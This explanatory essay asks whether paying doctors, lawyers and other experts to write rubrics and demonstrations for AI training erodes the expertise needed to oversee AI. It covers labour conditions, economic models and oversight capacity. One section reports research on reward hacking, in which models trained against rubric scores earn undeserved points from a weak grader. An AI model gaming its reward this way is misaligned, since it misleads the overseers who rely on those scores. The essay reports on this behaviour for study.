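# Will paying experts to train AI erode the expertise needed to oversee it?

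## What experts are paid to teach AI, and why oversight may depend on them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems pay doctors, lawyers, financial analysts, scientists and other professionals to teach those systems expert work. The professionals write model answers and marking schemes, and explain what is wrong with the AI's answers. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar workers to teach their own jobs to AI models, and presents the trade as both lucrative and bleak.

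The same professions supply many of the people who can tell whether an AI system's medical advice or legal drafting is sound. If the teaching helps AI take over the work, fewer people may learn it or stay in practice, and in time there may be too few who can catch the AI's mistakes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot remove, and this works only while there are people competent to do it.

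Expert demonstration labor is paid work in which professionals produce demonstrations, rubrics or critiques that developers use to train or test AI.

### How expert work enters training

A demonstration is an example of a task done well. For instance, a tax lawyer might answer a client's question with the advice a careful practitioner would give. Developers then train a model to imitate that answer, which makes the model more likely to respond to similar questions as the lawyer did. A demonstration shows one good answer, but not which features made it good or how much worse another answer would have been.

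A rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria for scoring an answer, supplies some of that. For HealthBench, a test of medical AI, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026). *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) gathered another 19,356 from 182 legal and finance professionals. Each PRBench criterion is a statement that is either true or false of an answer, with a whole-number weight between −10 and +10. A weight of 8 or more marks something essential to the answer. A negative weight marks a fault, such as discussing a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question.

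Rubrics began as tests, but developers now use them in reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics or programming a computer can often check an answer and issue the reward by itself. A legal memo has no such check, so the rubric stands in for one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the simplest formula:

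reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

Suppose a client asks whether it is too late to sue a builder. A lawyer writes a rubric for a memo answering the question: 5 points for the correct filing deadline, 3 for discussing the exception for defects discovered late, and 2 for a plain conclusion at the top. A memo that gets the deadline right and opens with a plain conclusion but omits the exception earns 7 of 10 points, a reward of 0.7.

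The model writes several memos on the same question, and a second AI model scores them. Suppose four memos score 10, 7, 5 and 2, for an average of 6. The training method that Gunjal and colleagues used compares each memo with the others in its group, so it makes memos like the first two more likely and memos like the last two less likely. Over thousands of questions, the model shifts toward whatever the criteria reward. Because no lawyer has to read the memos, a few hours of a lawyer's time can steer a very large number of attempts.

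Gunjal and colleagues also compared this method with imitation, using a small model and medical questions. The model scored 20.4% on HealthBench after imitating expert answers and 34.8% after training on human-written rubrics. HealthBench itself grades with physicians' rubrics, which probably favored the second method. The model did about as well, at 35.9%, when trained on rubrics that an AI model had drafted from reference answers, but it scored only 32.0% when the rubrics were drafted without them. Expert knowledge can therefore come from the reference answer instead of the rubric. It is unclear how widely this holds, because Chen and colleagues found that replacing machine-made rubrics with human ones raised the accuracy of AI judges by about 27% in a test on hard comparisons.

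Experts can also compare two answers and pick the better one without written criteria. Developers turn many of these preferences into a reward. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, call rubrics and preferences the two dominant forms of supervision in fields where no automatic check exists.

A critique is an expert's written account of what is right or wrong in a model's answer, and it can enter training in several ways. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), a model uses a judge's comments to revise an answer. Developers can treat the revision as a new demonstration or pair it with the original as a comparison. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the critic reasons about a short story's merits and then scores it. A stronger AI model stood in for a human expert as the critic in that paper and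 in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), which tested what makes critiques useful. Withholding privileged information about the task from the critic, such as the correct actions and the evaluation criteria, cut the trained models' success by 7.5% on average. Replacing detailed instructions on how to criticize with minimal ones did much less harm.

### What oversight asks of people

Oversight means checking AI output or behavior well enough to catch errors and act on them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that combines monitoring with intervention, and considers it effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. In the paper's example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. Whether the radiologist catches a mistake depends on how detectable it is and on the radiologist's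 ability to identify it, so the authority to overrule the tool is of little use without that ability.

To check the legal memo, an overseer has to know the right deadline or how to find it. The error is harder to notice when the memo reads well, cites a real statute, and calculates the deadline confidently but counts from the wrong event. The overseer also has to know what the criteria leave out. Suppose the memo that scored 10 relies on a ruling that a higher court has since overturned. No criterion mentions the ruling, so the memo keeps its full score until someone who knows the case law reads it.

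Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, produced gaps of this sort in an experiment. They trained small models on medical and science questions, using rubric scores as the reward, and had three stronger AI models judge the results. When a weak model did the marking, it increasingly awarded points that the answers didn't deserve. In medicine, the share of newly won points that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. A better marker kept that share to about a fifth or less. But even with the better marker, judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the model as it had been before training. Its answers had become more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Because the judges were AI models and the rubrics came from a collection that Chen and colleagues class as automatically generated, the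 experiment does not measure how much a careful expert's rubric would miss.

Some of what a rubric misses may be tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words. Yang and colleagues asked 51 lawyers to assess AI-written legal work that the researchers had produced at three levels of quality. When the lawyers compared pairs of answers, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match, but when they scored answers against expert-written rubrics, the figure was 0.150. The gap was narrower for individual judgments, with comparisons favoring the better answer 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may recognize persuasive force or strategic judgment without being able to list in advance what it consists of.

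Other explanations also fit these results. The better answers were usually longer, and length was associated with about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for them. Less experienced lawyers also did better with comparisons, though they have less tacit knowledge to draw on. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, adds that the researchers' method raised or lowered every quality of an answer together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, which rubrics capture well. The study makes it plausible that lawyers know more than their rubrics record, but doesn't show how much more.

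Verification capacity is people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check. The kind of error matters because a hospital could keep plenty of staff who can spot a missed fracture while losing those who can spot a wrong dose. Not every check requires a practicing professional, and human checking has limits even when a professional is available.

### The worry as a chain

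The fear that paid training work undermines oversight joins five claims, each leading to the next:

1. Experts record their judgment in demonstrations, rubrics and critiques.
2. Models learn the work from those records.
3. Demand falls for professionals who do the work, or for beginners who would have learned by doing it.
4. Fewer people gain the skill or keep it.
5. Oversight that needs the skill weakens.

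Any step in this chain can fail. The records may omit the tacit part of the job. A model may learn some tasks in a profession and leave the rest to people. Cheaper legal advice may bring in so many new clients that firms need more lawyers. People may keep up a skill through study or simulation after the paid work has gone. Overseers may also come to rely on different skills.

Displacement is a fall in a profession's paid work because machines do its tasks. Deskilling can mean that people lose a skill they had, or that a job comes to require less skill. Upskilling can mean the reverse of either. Non-formation means that newcomers never acquire a skill because the work that taught it has gone. Medical writers often call this never-skilling. Mis-skilling means learning a distorted skill from faulty AI output. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the terms deskilling, never-skilling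 and mis-skilling to Berzin and Topol.

Displacement, loss of skill and non-formation can happen separately. A law firm that dismisses half its lawyers has displaced them, though the rest may be as skilled as before. A radiologist who keeps the same job and salary but no longer reads scans unaided may lose skill without being displaced. Non-formation is the slowest to show, since a firm that stops training juniors still has its seniors and may notice nothing until they retire.

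### Paid training work and AI in general

The spread of AI could reduce demand for experts, erode their skills and weaken oversight no matter who trained the models. Suppose a model learned to draft contracts from public filings alone, with no lawyer paid to write a rubric. If it drafted well, firms would still give it the work their trainees used to do, and the trainees would lose that practice.

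The effect of the training work is the difference it makes to that outcome. Recorded expert judgment may let models do a job years sooner, do it better, or enter fields where public text teaches too little. The difference could be large in some professions and negligible in others. The work may also improve or erode the skills of the experts who do it. Evidence that AI users lose skill, or that firms hire fewer beginners, does not by itself show which of these causes is responsible.

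If the records that experts are paid to produce make little difference to what models can do, restricting the trade in them would protect few jobs and little skill. Requiring doctors to read some scans without AI could help whether or not the records make much difference.

The boundary between paid AI training and ordinary work is somewhat blurred, because ordinary work can teach models too. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that an expert who corrects an AI system's mistake during a normal workday also produces a record that the next system can learn from. A lawyer who refines a firm's own contract may also produce such a record, with no training company involved.

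### Who presses the worry, and who doubts it

The economists Catalini and colleagues connect paid expert work to oversight most directly. In their model, human checking erodes because automation removes the routine tasks on which beginners learn, and because senior experts supply the data that automates their own work, which the economists call the codifier's curse. Josh Dzieza, in a report for The Verge excerpted by Longreads, writes that each assignment lasts only until machines can mimic the skill, that people need years to develop another, and that "sooner or later, they're going to run out of skills to sell."

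Others focus on AI use in general. Ahmad Al-Dahle, chief technology officer of the rental company Airbnb, argued in a guest article for VentureBeat that companies are automating the entry-level jobs that train future evaluators, and that a rubric can capture only what its writer knew to measure. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion essay published by the World Economic Forum, argues that competence depends on practice, which AI is now taking over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar irony of automation in 1983.

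Doubters expect AI to support professionals more than it replaces them. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an opinion article about medicine, argues that AI will augment physicians, whom it already helps with tasks such as documentation, billing and scheduling. It grants that heavy reliance on AI may especially harm early-career doctors, who still have to learn through experience. Some who are worried also allow for a better outcome. Catalini and colleagues think AI-generated simulations could give people practice faster than traditional training does, and Al-Dahle accepts that researchers may yet find reliable ways for models to correct themselves.

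## Who does this work, how much of their time it takes, and what it does to their skills

Much of the work experts do to demonstrate tasks for AI goes through companies that recruit professionals as contractors and sell what they produce to AI developers. One of the largest is Mercor, founded in San Francisco in 2023. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills,’* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Mercor hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. In January 2026, Mercor's website listed average pay of $86 an hour and total payouts of about $2 million a day. A more recent company page lists more than $95 an hour and $4 million a day. In November, chief executive Brendan Foody announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that investors had valued the company at $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier.

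Handshake has spent over a decade helping college students find first jobs, a business that brings in just over $200 million. Its newer AI business grew from nothing to about $1 billion in annual revenue in little more than a year, according to Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), an article based on a podcast interview with Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord. Experts receive about 60% to 70% of the AI revenue. Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), the Verge report based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes two other large suppliers. Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals, and Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees.

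The suppliers' head counts are a poor guide to how many people are working. Foody writes that Mercor's network has more than five million experts, but $4 million a day split among five million people would be 80 cents each. Dzieza reports that around 30,000 people work on the platform each week. Some of the work requires no professional expertise, such as tagging Instagram videos for Meta, which about 5,000 people were doing through Mercor in 2025 at $21 an hour.

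Expert work is also a small part of the trade in data for AI. An article from ADM+S, an Australian research center, uses interviews with data workers, most of whom did general tasks such as drawing boxes around objects in images. They normally earned A$6 a day or less. Specialists in rich countries could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, but specialist tasks were rare and hard to get.

Pay for the same profession varies widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by a job board from the platforms' own listings, covers the four weeks to December 4, 2026. It gives these median advertised rates per hour:

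| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Part of the gap exists because platforms hire in different countries, but it remains wide among roles open to US residents. For those roles, the median rate across law, medicine and finance together was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October, and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics. These are advertised hourly rates, so a contractor who gets only four hours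 of work in a month still earns little.

### Who signs up

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists, among the people who do this work, corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and artists, full-time workers with a side job in the evenings, and people with new advanced degrees who cannot find a position. Academics also take part. About 61% of the experts behind *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of professional tasks, have ties to leading Chinese universities and research institutions, and all have at least three years of practical experience.

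Many of the people Dzieza interviewed had already lost work. Lindsay, an illustrator in her 50s, had lost 85% of her work within a year and blamed generative AI. Chris drafted episodes of an unscripted television show until the producers began using ChatGPT instead. Katya had moved from journalism to content marketing and found AI doing much of that work too. (All three names are pseudonyms.) Futurism describes an automotive journalist who lost his job in 2024 and later took up AI training.

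A weak job market has helped companies recruit people to train AI. In August 2025 Handshake reported that job postings on its site had fallen more than 16% in a year, while each posting drew 26% more applications. Handshake launched its AI training program the same year, so it was offering paid work to people who were struggling to find jobs through its site.

The size of each of these groups is unclear. Reporters investigating bad working conditions are more likely to hear from people who depend on the work than from, say, a radiologist who writes rubrics for a few hours on Sundays and is content with the money. The high rates for doctors and lawyers suggest that platforms have to compete for people with other options, but platforms might also pay well because few people are qualified.

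### How much time it takes

Mercor's figures allow a rough estimate of the time it buys:

$4,000,000 a day ÷ $86 an hour ≈ 46,500 hours a day

Spread across 30,000 contractors, that is about an hour and a half each per day, or 11 hours a week. If Mercor pays out at this rate every day of the year, and a full-time year is 2,000 hours, it buys about 8,500 full-time years of work annually.

The estimate combines the later payout figure with the January pay rate and a head count from early 2026. With the newer rate of $95, it falls to 42,100 hours a day, or about 7,700 full-time years. If the number of contractors doubled along with the payouts, the total would stay the same, but each contractor would average only five or six hours a week. Angelo reports that some contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, on projects that last weeks or months.

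The pay rate is the weakest part of the calculation because Mercor does not explain how it computes the average. If it averages over contractors, and the lower-paid ones work longer hours, the average hour costs less than $86 and Mercor pays for more hours than estimated. At $50 an hour, the same money would buy 80,000 hours a day, or 14,600 full-time years. Unpaid work would raise the total further. Chris told Dzieza that he sometimes turned off the time-tracking software and worked unpaid because he feared losing his place if he exceeded the target time.

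The United States has roughly a million physicians and somewhat more than a million lawyers. Even if all of Mercor's hours came from these two professions, 8,500 full-time years would be less than 0.5% of their combined working time. The hours also come from linguists, chefs, soccer commentators and many others. Handshake pays experts $600 million to $700 million a year, which would add 3,500 to 4,100 full-time years at Mercor's January rate. If the whole industry were ten times Mercor's size and hired only American doctors and lawyers, it would take up about 4% of their time.

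This work is currently too small to drain either profession of practitioners, but it could still matter in a small field. Suppose a medical subspecialty has 200 doctors, and 20 of them give up a day a week of clinical work to train AI. The field loses 2% of its clinical time, and the loss is more serious if those 20 are the ones who teach the residents.

The industry is small but may grow. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, in Advisor Perspectives, quotes Foody as saying that Mercor plans to grow its contractor base "by many orders of magnitude." Two orders of magnitude would mean three million contractors, more than all the physicians and lawyers in the United States. At today's average hours, they would do as much work as about 850,000 full-time workers. This growth is an ambition, and current figures don't show that AI developers would pay for it.

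All these figures measure only the time that experts give up, not how much models learn from it.

### Whether it draws people out of practice

How training work affects experts' own skills depends on what it replaces. A lawyer who sees clients all day and writes rubrics in the evening gives up leisure. One who cuts client work to three days a week gives up practice, and may be worse at it after a few years. A lawyer whose firm has closed gives up neither, and writing rubrics may be the only legal work available.

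Most of the cases reporters describe are like the lawyer whose firm has closed. Lindsay, Chris and Katya lost their work before they began training AI, so the training work cannot have drawn them away from their professions. Earlier contractors may have helped train the models that replaced them, but those models would have replaced them whether or not they later signed up to train AI.

Recent graduates are in a different position, because they have no practice to leave. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes two who couldn't find entry-level journalism jobs and took jobs training AI at Meta and xAI instead. Both said the work paid better than journalism. If the pay keeps such people from looking for newsroom jobs, training work could add to non-formation. But Darius Osborne, who took the job at Meta, said the steady income let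 him keep freelancing in his spare time.

Evidence of people leaving a good professional job to train AI is harder to find. A rate of $300 or $400 an hour might tempt a lawyer in a poorly paid field such as civil rights, but the work is irregular and comes without benefits, so it is a poor substitute for a salaried job. The instability that contractors complain about probably keeps some people in practice. If platforms offered doctors and lawyers secure careers at the same rates, contractors would be better off, but professionals would have more reason to leave practice.

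### A new profession, or a series of gigs

Foody calls AI training "a new category of work" and argues that demand for specialized knowledge grows as models become more capable. He points to more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with tasks on which nobody has yet evaluated a model. Lord similarly argues that demand for Handshake's work keeps rising because each generation of models needs harder tasks than the last. Handshake's growth so far is consistent with that, and Lord expects revenue to reach $2 billion. Data annotator, a broader job title, ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing US jobs, and experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS.

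Some contractors are paid well. Dzieza met a playwright earning $10,000 a month, and a contractor told the Advisor Perspectives columnist that they would never again make as much money. The columnist is skeptical about how many jobs AI will create but considers professional AI training a clear example of new work.

Most of the workers in Dzieza's report describe work that is less like a career. Katya's first project, which she enjoyed, stopped two days after she joined and was soon canceled. On a later, nearly identical project, she had to produce harder material in the same time for $8 an hour less. Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said demands rose and pay fell as projects went on. Tasks often arrived without warning, sometimes at night, and people rushed to claim them before they ran out. Software called Insightful tracked contractors' computers to the second, and the company could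 deduct time the software classed as unproductive.

Terms can change quickly. Mercor ended the Meta project in November 2025, though contractors had expected it to run at least until the end of the year. Wilkins, in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*, cites Business Insider's reporting that Mercor then offered them nearly identical work at $16 an hour, 24% less than before. The offer promised steadier work and a higher cap on hours. This was low-skilled tagging, but the lawyers and scientists in Dzieza's report also complained of contradictory instructions and threats to remove people who worked too slowly.

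A Mercor spokesperson replied that project-based contract work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. That is a fair description of contract work, but it fits poorly with the idea of a new profession. The work also starts and stops because an AI developer buys a batch of data, waits to see how it affects the model, and then often wants something else. A supplier that cannot predict the next order has little reason to promise steady hours.

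Secrecy makes it harder to build a career. Contractors usually do not know which company they are working for, and if they find out, they are not allowed to tell anyone, so they can describe their work only in general terms. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this keeps workers from using their experience to bargain for better pay. Even a gifted rubric writer may have to start over at each platform with an automated interview, rather than carrying a reputation from one employer to the next as a surgeon or an accountant can.

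The plaintiffs in three class-action lawsuits filed against Mercor within six months make an argument that partly resembles Foody's. They say AI training is an entirely new kind of work, which the company teaches people to do and which they can do only on its platform. They cite this as evidence that the contractors are really employees, entitled to employee protections. If courts agree, the work might become steadier, though suppliers might also move more of it abroad.

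Even if AI training became a stable career, it would depend on other professions to train its recruits. Xpertbench required its experts to have three years of experience, which they gained in clinics, offices and laboratories. The platforms do not teach medicine or law, so a contractor who was very good at writing rubrics but had never practiced medicine would have little to put in a medical rubric.

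### Whether the work sharpens or dulls its writers

Deliberate practice, a term from the psychologist Anders Ericsson, means working repeatedly on tasks at the edge of one's ability, with a clear goal and quick feedback on mistakes. Writing rubrics resembles it in some ways.

The work involves hard cases, because developers often want only problems that their models cannot yet solve, which contractors call stumpers. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes how experts write a prompt, run it on leading models, score the answers against a rubric of 10 to 40 criteria, and revise the prompt until it is difficult enough. A tax lawyer who did this for a month might think through more awkward cases than in a month of ordinary returns.

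The work also makes people put their standards into words. Some contractors write out every step they took to reach a model answer, which AI developers call a reasoning trace. This may expose gaps in their understanding, as teaching often does. Students who explain material to others tend to learn it better than those who only study it. But professionals with 20 years' experience have less to learn than students, so they may gain much less from explaining what they already know.

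The resemblance is weakest in feedback. For *AgenticVBench* (2026), a test of AI on video production, experts had colleagues review their rubrics for ambiguity, difficulty and whether a grader could observe what each criterion described. Xpertbench's applicants did a trial task, which a senior expert reviewed and could send back for revision. Such reviews can teach people to write clearer criteria. They also bring people's standards closer together, as happens when examiners train by marking the same papers and comparing scores. But people who agree can still be wrong, since a whole panel can share an outdated belief.

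In ordinary practice, events correct some of these beliefs. If the lawyer writing the rubric about suing a builder has the filing deadline wrong and no reviewer notices, the model loses points for getting it right, and the lawyer may take the low score as proof that the question is hard for the model. With a real client, the mistake could come out when the other side moved to dismiss the case. Doctors likewise hear when a patient comes back worse, but they usually can't get that feedback on a rubric because the patient is invented.

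Some projects imitate professional work more closely. In what Mercor calls world-building, teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers play the staff of an invented company and produce a hundred or more emails, forecasts and presentations, which another team uses to create difficult tasks. This exercises more of the job than writing a checklist does, including some of the coordination between colleagues. But there is no real client to object to a forecast, and one worker described 16-hour days, which are poor conditions for learning.

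Time pressure can lead contractors to hand the difficult thinking to a chatbot, so that they get paid without getting any practice. One retail specialist had eight hours to produce each stumper, then five, then three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots to make the problem harder, then asked another whether the result sounded like AI. The suppliers forbid this, but the shrinking time limits encourage it.

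The four freelance journalists interviewed by the Reuters Institute described different effects on their skills, depending on their tasks. Khaleda Khan spent six months at xAI checking the sources behind the chatbot Grok's answers, working out how it had reached them and correcting made-up facts. She said she used many of her journalistic skills. Bettina Blass wrote rules for a tool that turns press releases into news articles, which meant spelling out basics such as putting the most important facts first. Osborne, who labeled AI-generated videos, felt he was "not using journalism skills at all." Bisma Farooq, who blurred identifying details in images and flagged incorrect language, said that creativity and thinking ability decline in such work.

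These are four people's impressions, and none of them took a skills test. But they suggest that industry-wide averages would mean little, because the same employer assigns tasks as different as tagging images and tracing an invented quotation.

Khan's work was close to oversight. People who spend months looking for errors in AI answers may become better at finding them, at least the kinds they keep seeing, even if they gain nothing as reporters or lawyers. That would add to verification capacity, but the gain might not last if the next model makes different errors. A lawyer who writes rubrics full-time may get quicker at spotting an invented citation but lose touch with new rulings, which practicing lawyers learn about through their cases.

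Experts who write rubrics also risk learning to notice only what a rubric can include. The JudgmentBench experiment made it plausible that some of a lawyer's judgment can't be written down as a list. If so, months of writing lists would exercise only the judgment that can be.

### How to measure the effect

Settling the question would require measuring the same people's skills before and after they do the work. Platforms already collect some of this data. Xpertbench's experts, for example, had to pass an exam in their field before they started, and a second exam of equal difficulty six months later would show how each person's score had changed.

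That change alone could be misleading. Some people pass an entrance exam partly by luck, and their scores will tend to fall on a second test even if their skill has not. People who find the work hard may also leave before the second exam, which would make the remaining group look better. So the study needs to include a comparison group that passed the same exam and to follow everyone who started.

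Since platforms have more applicants than places, a lottery would be a fair way to create the two groups. Half of the qualified lawyers would start at once, and the other half would wait six months. After the six months, both groups would draft a memo without AI and then look for planted errors in AI-written memos. Some errors would be typical of AI, such as an invented case, and others would require knowledge of recent rulings. Graders would not know which group each lawyer was in. The researchers would also record how many hours each person spent on client work and on AI training for other platforms.

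The number of people required depends on how small an effect the study should be able to detect. For a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small but worth knowing about, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 392

The 1.96 corresponds to the customary 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. The two groups together would need fewer than 800 people, under 3% of Mercor's 30,000 contractors, but the study would need more to allow for dropouts or to compare professions.

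The researchers should report results separately for people who were practicing when they applied and people who had already stopped. For working lawyers, the question is whether evenings spent on rubrics add any skill beyond what they gain from a day with clients. Lawyers who have been out of work for a year may already be losing skill. If their scores hold steady while those of similar lawyers on the waiting list fall, the training work has preserved some skill.

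## How recorded expert judgment becomes automated work

Even if writing rubrics keeps a lawyer's skills sharp, the rubrics may help automate other lawyers' work. Catalini and colleagues express this mechanism, the codifier's curse, as an equation.

### The codifier's curse as an equation

The economists track K, the total knowledge available for automating work. It grows when people do research and when digital systems record what experts do:

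dK/dt = δ(A + K_IP)(T_nm + T_m) + βT_nm

- dK/dt is the rate at which K grows.
- A is public knowledge, such as scientific papers and openly released AI models.
- K_IP is private knowledge, such as a company's data and its logs of unusual cases. K is the sum of A and K_IP.
- δ is the productivity of research.
- T_nm is human time spent on work that nobody can yet reduce to a metric, chiefly directing AI and checking its output.
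- T_m is human time spent on measurable work, such as carrying out a planned experiment. In the research term, T_nm and T_m include only time spent on research.
- β is the capture rate, or how much usable knowledge digital systems extract from an hour of T_nm.

The research term, δ(A + K_IP)(T_nm + T_m), is a product, so researchers achieve more in the same time when they have more knowledge to build on. The extraction term, βT_nm, adds the same amount per expert hour no matter how large K already is.

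More knowledge makes automation cheaper. In the fuller version of the model, the cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the product of computing power and knowledge, K. Automation pays once that cost falls below the wage. Suppose a firm pays a lawyer $100 to review a lease, and automating the review would cost $150. If K doubles, the cost of automation falls to $75 and the firm no longer needs the lawyer for leases. The curse is that lawyers helped K grow by correcting an AI system's earlier lease reviews.

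In a hypothetical example, K starts at 100, research adds 5% of K a year, and extraction adds 5 a year. At first, each supplies half of the growth. By the time K reaches 400, research adds 20 a year and extraction still adds 5, a fifth of the total. But K reaches 400 in 18 years, compared with 28 without extraction, because research has built on what the experts' records added early. Experts' records can therefore have brought automation forward by a decade even if they account for little of the current year's progress.

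T_nm includes ordinary work with AI as well as paid training. If American doctors and lawyers spent a tenth of their working time checking AI output, they would spend more than 200,000 full-time years on it annually, about 24 times the roughly 8,500 that Mercor buys across all professions. The paid hours would need a capture rate 24 times as high to add as much to K. Their rate may well be that high, because a rubric can be used for training as it is, while a doctor's correction usually stays in the hospital's records.

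Nobody has measured the capture rate, however. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models how AI vendors and employers codify expertise, and calls the speed of that process the model's least identified parameter. In its simulation, a firm's senior staff halves by 2037 if the firm captures their judgment and by 2051 if only the vendor's models improve, but this 14-year difference depends on an assumed capture rate.

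### Why experts sell anyway

Catalini and colleagues compare the experts' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off than if they had cooperated. If all experts withheld their knowledge, they would stay scarce and well paid. But an expert's knowledge is rarely unique, so if one refuses to sell it, a competitor can sell it instead.

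The table below uses invented figures. Two experts can each sell their knowledge for $50,000. If one sells, AI takes over some of the work and each expert loses $40,000 in future earnings. If both sell, the AI is better and each loses $70,000 instead. The entries show each expert's net gain or loss.

| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A: $0; B: $0 | A: −$40,000; B: +$10,000 |
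| **A sells** | A: +$10,000; B: −$40,000 | A: −$20,000; B: −$20,000 |

If expert B refuses to sell recorded judgment to an AI developer, expert A gains $10,000 by selling. If B sells, A loses $20,000 by selling too but $40,000 by holding out. A therefore sells either way, and so does B, though both would be better off if neither sold. In a profession of a million people, one refusal changes even less, because a developer who needs 300 experts can ask someone else.

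The dilemma exists only if the experts' records help AI learn the work better than it otherwise would. If AI would learn equally well from other sources, both experts would lose $70,000 whatever they did, and the fee would offset part of that loss. Many of the contractors Dzieza interviewed had already lost their usual work, so they had little left to protect by refusing. The table also leaves out clients, who may gain more from cheap legal advice than the two experts lose.

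Collective bargaining can change who profits from data deals. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) found in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that only seven of the 24 major deals they examined paid the people who had created the data. Journalists at Le Monde secured a 25% share of revenue through their union. Bargaining of this kind improves the terms of a sale, but it doesn't keep the knowledge out of AI training, and it is harder to arrange among contractors who live in different countries and don't know who the buyer is.

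### What recording does to the expert's skill

A surgeon can operate just as well after writing a rubric. Catalini and colleagues describe extraction as a transfer of value from workers to the owners of capital, but their equation for human experience has no term for recording expert judgment. In the equation, experience grows with real or simulated practice and fades over time.

The harm must therefore come from what employers and workers do once AI can perform the task. Employers may give experts less of the work, so the experts get less practice. They may also pay less, which drives some experienced people out, or hire fewer beginners. None of this is inevitable. The bankers who helped build *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI on investment banking, expected automation to free up time to win more deals.

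Catalini and colleagues leave the curse out of their core model to keep the mathematics manageable. Their main result about declining oversight depends on people getting less practice as AI improves. It would still hold if every expert refused to sell their knowledge, as long as computing power alone made AI good enough to replace routine work.

Recorded expertise can also help people check AI. In the model, checking costs more when mistakes take longer to surface, and audited records shorten the wait. An archive of lease clauses that courts have struck down would let a junior lawyer catch in minutes a mistake that might otherwise come out in a lawsuit years later. The economists also say experts' corrections help keep AI systems doing what people intend. Recorded expertise could therefore strengthen or weaken oversight, depending on whether the records do more to make checking easier or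 to reduce people's practice.

### Why a few hundred experts may be enough

Economists call data nonrival because one person's use of it leaves no less for others. A developer can use the same rubric in millions of training attempts, much as factories once played back machinists' recorded movements. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that reuse has practical limits, since data goes out of date and test questions lose their value once they leak into training. Still, because data can be reused so widely, the small share of professionals' time spent on AI training doesn't determine how much work that training can automate.

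Useful datasets can be very small. BankerToolBench trained models on 80 tasks and tested them on 20 others, though each task came with more than 100 criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, a study by Surge AI, trained a small model on about 900 prompts with expert-written rubrics. On new prompts, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about level with a model 60 times its size that had not received this training. Its score also rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on an instruction-following test that a different team designed.

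If each of the study's 1,000 training prompts took ten hours to write and review, which is a guess, the whole set required about five years of full-time work. At that rate, Mercor's contractors could produce 1,700 such sets a year.

Surge AI, which sells this kind of data, reported a single training run with no comparison group trained on AI-written rubrics. The prompts were mostly for business writing and scheduling, so the study shows that models can learn to follow complicated instructions from a few examples, but not that 900 examples would teach a model to practice law. A second experiment used a much larger model, with 355 billion parameters, and a simulated company's customer support desk. The model's success rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8% on new tasks, and by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests.

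### How much expert-written data adds

How much experts add to a model's ability depends on what it could have learned without them. In some fields a computer can check the answer. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a check is in effect a rubric with one criterion. Somebody still has to write the problems, but no expert has to say what makes an answer good.

Models have also learned a great deal from public text. Payroll research cited by Catrinescu found that employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on documented knowledge, such as textbooks and written procedures. If AI caused that fall, which is disputed, models could have learned much of the relevant work without developers paying anyone to explain it.

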